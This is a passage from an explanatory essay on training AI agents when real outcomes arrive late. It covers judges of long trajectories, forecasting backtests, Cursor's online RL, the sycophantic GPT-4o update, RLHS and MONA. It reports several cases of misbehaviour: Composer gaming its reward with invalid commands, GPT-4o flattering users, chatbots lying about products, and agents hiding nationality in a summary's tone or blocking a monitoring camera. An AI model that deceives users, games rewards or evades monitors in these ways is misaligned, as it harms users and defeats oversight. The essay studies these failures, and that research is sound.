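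Despite this weakness, the method raised a small model's success rate from 66.1% with GRPO to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Both simulators supplied the final score, so the researchers did not have to rely on a judge for it.

*HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its failures. The model rereads the whole failed trajectory, chooses up to three steps that contributed to the failure and writes a correction for each. It is then trained, at those steps only, to act without the correction as it would have acted with it.

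| Method | Multi-turn function calls | Tasks in simulated apps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| HINT-SD | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Locating the agent's mistake made corrections more effective. A correction just before the faulty step raised the agent's success rate on function calls by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points when the same correction came at the start of the task.

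The model's diagnoses were imperfect, though. A stronger model separately picked the same step as the source of the error for 85% of the obvious errors, such as a failed command, but for only 57% of the errors in reasoning. Using the stronger model to write the corrections raised the success rate on function calls from 41.9% to 48.6%. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the training depends on whether the feedback identifies the real failure.

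Like RUDDER, HCAPO and HINT-SD need finished attempts, so neither could learn from a loan decision until its outcome was final.

### Environments that give more help

An agent may fail every attempt at a long task, which leaves it no successes to learn from. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) addresses this by changing the feedback the agent gets from its environment during training. In a simulated science lab, an ordinary environment might report only that a wire is now connected. Early in training, the modified environment sometimes suggests a useful next action. Later, it adds information, such as that one part of the circuit still has no power.

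Yuan and colleagues then tested the agents without this help. Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, the average score was 2.8 percentage points higher than after ordinary training. But one model's score fell from 41% to 34% on tasks where the user had left out necessary information, probably because it had learned to follow suggestions instead of asking questions. All the scores are somewhat too high because they tested each model every five training steps and recorded only its best result.

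The simulator still determines whether the agent succeeded, and someone must know the task well enough to write useful hints. That is realistic for a school science experiment, but nobody could write such hints for a start-up in a new market, because its founder is still trying to find out which action would be useful next.

### Judges and long trajectories

Many tasks have no automated test, so developers use a language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes then become part of the training data. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of judges for long computer tasks, found that a judge may correctly identify that the agent produced the requested output but miss one action that made the attempt unacceptable. For example, an agent might produce the right report after deleting some of the user's other files.

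A judge that reads only the final answer can't detect faults that leave that answer unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on 400 attempts from a simulated customer-support desk, some with a deliberate fault. The judge flagged 34–76% of the attempts whose fault left the final reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching faultless attempts just as often because it received the same text for both. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it found all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean attempts.

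Checking every step is harder in longer trajectories. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Aligning Agents via Planning*, 2026) asked automated judges to pick the better trajectory in each of 1,171 pairs. The best judge averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs shorter than 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but it fell sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than guessing. Judges that read both trajectories at once lost the most accuracy, probably because they had twice as much to read.

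The longest single trajectory in that test had about 30,000 tokens, and a nine-hour attempt with 730 turns can be far longer. KLong avoids part of this problem because its judge reads the finished code instead of the whole trajectory, but the judge can't detect faults that don't show in the code.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also found biases that training could reinforce. Judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls, and some rewarded an agent for repeating a failed command unchanged. In long conversations, judges could overlook a safety violation at the end if the earlier steps had gone well.

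These results are limited because a panel of three other language models supplied most of the "correct" answers, although two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on most pairs. The judges also included GPT-5 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar decline in the longest quarter of its trajectories, where judges' accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points in grading individual steps and by 10.8 to 21.7 points in finding the first error. One model's accuracy fell relatively little when it reasoned before answering, so better judges may reduce the problem.

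When successes are rare, even an accurate judge can cause training to reinforce many failures. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports judge accuracies of up to 90.9% on phone tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts, and a judge is right 90% of the time for successes and failures alike. Of 1,000 attempts, the judge will pass 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so half of the attempts that training reinforces are failures. If the judge is right 70% of the time, 79% of them are failures.

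Testing an agent with judges similar to those used to train it can hide these errors. Chen and colleagues warn that both sets of judges may make the same assumptions about what counts as progress. A second measure not used in training is therefore useful here, as it is for the lender choosing between versions.

### Training on the past

When the real result takes years, a developer can train the agent on old questions whose answers are already known. For example, the agent gets the question "Will this company's sales grow by at least 10% next year?", dated December 2024, and only the information available at that time. The developer already has the 2025 sales figures, so it can score the forecast immediately.

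A simple reward is 1 minus the squared error. If the agent forecasts a 70% chance that sales will grow by 10% and they do, it gets 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If they don't, it gets 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Over many questions, the agent gets the highest average reward by reporting its true estimate of the probability. An investment task can work the same way. The agent chooses from a list of shares from a past date, and its reward is the actual return on the shares it picks.

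This is a backtest that the developer also uses for training, which makes leaked information more dangerous. Suppose an agent answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly when it has to forecast, but finds the answer in 20% of cases, perhaps on a web page that someone updated later. Its measured accuracy will be 68%. Attempts that find the answer score best, so training reinforces the searches that led to it. If the agent learns to find leaked answers half the time, its measured accuracy will rise to 80% without any improvement in its forecasts.

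A model's training text may describe the outcomes it is being tested on predicting. To avoid this, the developer needs questions from after that text ends. This is feasible for one-year questions, but a fair test of ten-year judgment in 2026 would require a model trained on nothing written after 2016, which would be far weaker than current models. Hiding company names helps only partly, since a description of an unusual product can identify its maker.

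The choice of questions can also bias training. If a developer collects questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of 2030?", most of those with a final answer so far will be ones where the event happened. Training on these repeats the mistake of deleting undecided loans. Developers can avoid it by using only questions whose deadline has passed, whatever the answer.

Even a clean set of questions is drawn from the past, so what the agent learns can be as outdated as an old surrogate index. Thousands of questions can also depend on a few shared events, as the mortgage backtests did on one housing crisis. For example, an agent trained on company results from 2020 and 2021 would see many companies but only one pandemic.

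Finally, old records can show whether a forecast was right. Like a lender's loan records, though, they can't show the results of decisions nobody made, such as changing the company's prices or funding a start-up that every investor refused, so past outcomes are better for training a model to forecast than for training it to manage.

### Which work has a quick, trustworthy score

The most suitable tasks are those where a checker can test what matters as soon as the agent finishes.

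| Work | Quick score | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | A program checks the proof | Whether the theorem is useful |
| Making a program faster | Its measured speed | Whether it still works in unusual cases |
| Fixing a software bug | Automated tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Forecasting next week's sales | The sales figures | Whether the forecasts will hold up when conditions change |
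| Writing a research report | A judge's opinion | Errors that the judge can't detect |
| Approving loans | Early missed payments | Most of the defaults |
| Choosing a research direction | Experts' opinions | Whether it leads to a discovery |

Scores vary in quality even near the top of the table. According to Chen and colleagues, studies of a widely used bug-fixing benchmark found that a substantial share of the reported solutions reflected weak tests or leaked training data instead of real repairs. A developer can improve such tests within days and rerun them, but for loans and research directions the missing evidence takes years to arrive, and more computing power does not make it arrive sooner.

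Most long jobs combine work that can be tested quickly with work whose results take years to arrive. A start-up founder has to write software, answer customers and decide what to build. A developer can train an agent to write the software using tests that run in minutes, but the only full test of the decision about what to build is whether the company eventually succeeds.

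## What short-term feedback teaches an AI agent

An agent trained on tasks with quick scores will also do slower work, because companies use one model for many kinds of jobs. The agent that writes the start-up's software may also advise the founder on what to build. The argument that this is risky runs as follows:

1. Training scores what an agent does within a window, which closes when the attempt ends or soon afterwards.
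2. Some important consequences of the work come after the window has closed.
3. Training makes any behavior that raised the score more common, whether its later consequences are good or bad.
4. The agent therefore gets no feedback on those consequences. How it handles them depends on generalization, meaning how it carries habits from scored situations over to things nobody scored.

Suppose the agent has to speed up a slow page on the start-up's website. It can add a quick patch, which passes the tests in 85% of attempts, or redesign the database, which passes in 60% because the agent sometimes runs out of time. The patch will start losing customers' orders in a year, when the site has more users. If the agent begins by choosing each approach half the time, and each round of training scales the probability of each approach in proportion to its pass rate, the agent will choose the patch 97%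 of the time after ten rounds.

The conclusion needs a correction, because in this example the score itself favored the patch, so generalization did not settle the choice. If both approaches had passed equally often, training would have left the agent with whatever habit it already had. If the redesign had passed more often, training would have taught the agent the better habit, even though the tests measure nothing that happens a year later. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which of these situations applies.

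### Code that passes its tests

Bug fixing has some of the best quick scores, so it is a hard test of the claim that quick scores leave out important consequences. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for a widely used bug-fixing benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

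Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the automated tests. Some of that is ordinary disagreement, since they also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. After allowing for this, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under maintainers' review than on the tests. The reasons for rejection included poor style, damage elsewhere in the program, and failure to fix the bug.

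An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows what the missing work looked like. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 programming tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts in detail and found none that a project could have used unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, on tasks that took the original programmers 1.3 hours on average.

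These studies don't show that training on tests caused the omissions. The agents had one attempt and no comments from a reviewer, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The newest model in the 2026 study dates from 2025, so current models may do better. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI notes in an article on coding evaluations that a project's tests may be too strict because their writers wanted to check one particular change. To look for such cases, METR gave the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one bug.

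When maintainers review a change, they predict how much trouble it will cause them later rather than measure it. Their prediction is available the same day, which supports the main objection to the argument, that judges can foresee consequences and so a score can cover events after the window. METR makes a similar point about AI judges. If they can reliably assess qualities that tests miss, the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier.

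### Users as judges

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses its users' reactions to train a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version of the reward, in which the model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The average is zero at 25%, so the model learns to suggest nothing when the chance is lower than that.

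Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes left the number of accepted suggestions per request almost the same, so the benefit was fewer interruptions. Short-term feedback suits this product well because the programmer knows at once whether a suggestion was what they meant to type.

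The same approach carries more risk with an agent that edits whole programs. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours, and usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of a proposed edit. In a randomized comparison, edits from a version trained this way were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit stays is a better sign of quality than whether the user first accepted it. But if a fault takes six months to appear, Cursor could have released about 880 newer versions by then.

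Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after its staff noticed that the agent was making far fewer edits.

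Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will complain. That holds if users notice the problem and dislike it, but in April 2025, ChatGPT users liked a model that was getting worse.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

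The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably strengthened the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Because it had changed several things at once, its account can't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

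The account is better evidence about how OpenAI chose the version. Before the release, the company tested the model with a small number of users, comparing ratings, preferences between answers and usage. These results looked good, as did most of its other tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The user trial measured much the same immediate approval that the new reward encouraged, so it was unlikely to reveal the side effects of seeking approval.

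OpenAI found the fault in two days partly because anyone could see it in a single conversation. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn about harms that build up over many conversations, such as dependence, regret and withdrawal from other people. They argue that training relies on immediate approval because it is plentiful, while the effects of advice on someone's life appear late and are hard to observe or trace to one answer. Tests of single conversations would also miss these harms.

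Part of their evidence is weak. Press reports from families describe weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot, but these reports don't establish how common this is or how much of it the chatbot caused. They also cite research in which sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to help others. This is more direct evidence that approval and benefit can diverge.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. To do that, a developer needs a way to learn about long-term satisfaction before training ends.

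### Showing judges the consequences

Developers can simulate the consequences of an agent's advice and collect the rating afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* on chatbots that advise shoppers. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three on offer is 8K. A chatbot that falsely claims two of them are will get a better immediate rating than an honest one, which disappoints the customer, because the deceived customer leaves expecting an 8K television.

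When customers rate a chatbot, they are predicting how their purchase will turn out, based on information the chatbot supplied. Training on these ratings can therefore raise them by making customers too optimistic. This weakens the objection that judges can foresee consequences, at least when they depend on the agent for the facts.

In RLHS, a second language model plays the customer and decides what to buy. It rates the conversation only after the simulation shows whether the product met the customer's needs. The chatbot can't improve the simulated product by exaggerating, so it scores better only by helping the customer choose well.

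As Liang and colleagues trained one model on immediate ratings, the ratings rose and the benefit to the customer fell below zero. On their scale for that benefit, buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

They then had 200 people use the finished chatbots, half with each kind. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

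| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only ratings given before the outcome would have seen no real difference between the chatbots, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

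The test suited simulation because the outcome depended mostly on whether a product had a certain feature, which the simulator could look up. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, many-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations. For the start-up, the simulator would have to predict how customers, competitors and investors will behave for ten years. Liang and colleagues show in theory that an inaccurate simulator still gives the chatbot no reason to mislead people, as long as the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells them. But the chatbot would learn those errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that quick patches last for years, training will favor patches.

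### What models already know

Another objection is that models contain a lot of information about the world. A model trained on thousands of accounts of failed software projects can probably predict that the patch will break, even if no training score covered the following year.

The agent applies that knowledge in its work only if training leaves it inclined to do so. In the start-up example, the patch gets the better score even if the agent can describe exactly how the patch will fail. An agent can also use its knowledge to protect its score. Composer had some ability to recognize tasks it was likely to fail, and in training it learned to use this ability to avoid the penalty instead of warning the user.

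There is some direct evidence on how habits spread. Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping advice, then tested them on unrelated questions about facts, flattery and privacy:

| | Before training | After immediate ratings | After ratings with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for avoiding invented facts | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
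| Refusing privacy-violating requests | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Immediate ratings made the model slightly worse on all three, while ratings that accounted for the outcome made it better. The declines are small enough that some could be due to chance, and these are small models by current standards. The improvements are more encouraging because they suggest that scoring some work by its consequences can influence a model's behavior on work that wasn't scored that way. Developers still can't confirm this for work with delayed outcomes until those outcomes arrive.

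### Longer windows and hidden strategies

The developer can also lengthen the window, as KLong's developers did. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work alone for hours at a time. Cursor will then get feedback less often, but each reaction will be to a finished piece of work. A longer window brings more consequences into the score, but it also rewards the agent for any sequence of actions that leads to a high score, including ones its overseers don't understand.

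The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesirable strategy that requires at least two steps. This is harder to detect than a single bad action because each step can look harmless. An early step can also make the evaluation of later steps less reliable.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), scores each step separately:

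- Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step according to its own reward plus all the rewards that follow.
- MONA reinforces a step according to its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. The overseer's estimate must not depend on what happened afterwards, unlike most of the step-level scores in the previous section, which help assign credit for a final result.

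In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered every case. Suppose the agent gets 0.9 for its tests, whether they are thorough or trivial, and its program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. The total is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favors trivial tests. MONA scores the test-writing step at 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favor them. In the experiment, the agent with ordinary training got higher measured rewards but did worse on a separate, better set of tests.

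In this experiment, MONA removed the pressure towards trivial tests but did not reward thorough ones, so the model's tests depended on the habits it already had, as the original argument describes. An overseer who also valued coverage could have directly taught the model to write thorough tests.

The second experiment used artificial loan applications. An agent had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. By design, the applicant's cash flow gave the right decision in 70% of cases, and nationality gave it in all of them. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, so the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher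 had very little income to spare. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third was a simple grid game in which an agent, monitored by a camera, is supposed to push one box into a hole. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes for a double reward, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to perform well. Even with quite inaccurate estimates, there was still a range of horizons long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

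The experiments show that the mechanism works, but they give little evidence of how often real agents would find such strategies. Two of them had only two steps, and the researchers had built a tempting trick into each one. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

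### The cost of judging each step

MONA limits the agent to strategies whose value an overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have scored it badly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The rules of Go determine who won, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. When the score is imperfect, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands may be good or may be exploiting a flaw in the evaluation.

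MONA also doesn't prevent undesirable behavior that takes only one step. GPT-4o could flatter a user in a single answer, and the programming agent could still write code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. An agent can learn to make a bad step look promising to the overseer. The developer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge it accurately, which becomes harder as agents do more between checks.

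RLHS and MONA give opposite advice. In RLHS, Liang and colleagues found that scoring answers by judges' forecasts can reward misleading answers, and they recommend showing judges what happened. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues warn that scoring by what happened brings back multi-step tricks. They tested this on the loan applications. A fixed copy of the model finished each case, and its decision was used to score the agent's summary. The agent again learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the copy used that signal in its decisions.

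The two results are more compatible than they first appear. A shopping chatbot has a short conversation before the customer makes one decision, so it has little room for a long strategy, and misleading claims are the greater danger. An agent that runs a company for months can affect its own records, its customers and its evaluators, so a good final result is weaker evidence that each step was acceptable.

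When results are years away, a developer can still judge an agent's steps now, and those judgments are less affected by luck than the results are. Suppose 12% of start-ups succeed with one way of choosing products and 8% with another. The developer would need about 880 finished start-ups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and might wait up to ten years for them. Experienced investors could compare the two methods today.

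The overseers may be wrong, however, and collecting more of their judgments won't help if they share the same mistake. The recruiters described earlier also judged applicants before the results were known, and their choices poorly predicted who would be hired. Overseers' judgments therefore need to be checked against real outcomes, even if those outcomes never enter the agent's reward.

A developer could ask several overseers to judge decisions from ten years ago without knowing the results, then use the overseers whose forecasts were best. With frequent updates, it is hard to use outcomes to choose overseers without also training the agent on them. If the developer retrains an automated overseer on the results of every version of the agent, strategies that produced good results will score better when later versions use them, even if nobody understands why they worked. The agent is then being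 trained on outcomes, with a delay.

### When the next version comes first

Even if later consequences don't enter the training score, the developer may still see them before building the next model, depending on the time between versions. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one about every ten weeks. A harm that took a year to appear would have emerged about five updates later.

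A faulty model has greater consequences when it helps build its successor. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but if a faulty model has already written training tasks or judged answers for the next model, withdrawing it doesn't remove its influence on the successor.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. As quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the rule would at first bar developers, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend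 the period substantially.

Anthropic has begun with a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the period could grow. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate given the danger.

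The proposal's main purpose is to slow self-improvement. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Following the 14-day version throughout would delay full automation by about two weeks. Lifland describes the estimates as highly uncertain and would prefer a longer wait.

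The wait also gives a developer time to observe the model. How much the developer could learn depends on how quickly problems appear. The table assumes that cases of a given problem are most frequent at the start and then decline at a constant rate, as conversions do in the simplest model of delayed purchases.

| Average time for a case to appear | Seen after 14 days | Seen after 60 days | Seen after 90 days |
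|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 days | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| 1 year | 4% | 15% | 22% |
| 3 years | 1% | 5% | 8% |

A 14-day wait would have been long enough to catch the over-agreeable GPT-4o, if enough people were using it. Maintainers could also review a new model's code in that time. A 60- to 90-day wait might reveal growing dependence on a chatbot and some of the fraud that a payment model missed.

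A developer can discover a problem after seeing only some of the cases. If a model's work will eventually cause 10,000 software failures, with an average delay of three years, about 790 will happen in the first 90 days. But software written by people and by older models also fails, so the developer would need to compare these failures with those from similar work by an older model.

Some outcomes have a minimum delay longer than the wait, so none of them arrive before it ends. For example, no loan that an agent approves could be 90 days past due by then. The wait would also be too short to show whether a company strategy succeeds or a research direction produces useful results.

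The wait has another limit. During those 60 to 90 days, the rule bars the developer from using the model to improve future models, which is the work the rule is meant to make safer. The developer can observe customers using the model, test it on past research problems with known answers, and let it do safety research. It then has to assume that the model will behave similarly when it helps design its successor, so it still relies on generalization, although with more evidence than before.

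A developer could keep observing after the wait ends by giving the new model and an older one random shares of the same work and following both for two years. The results would come too late for the next model, but they would show which early signs had predicted later problems, and the developer could look for those signs during later waits.
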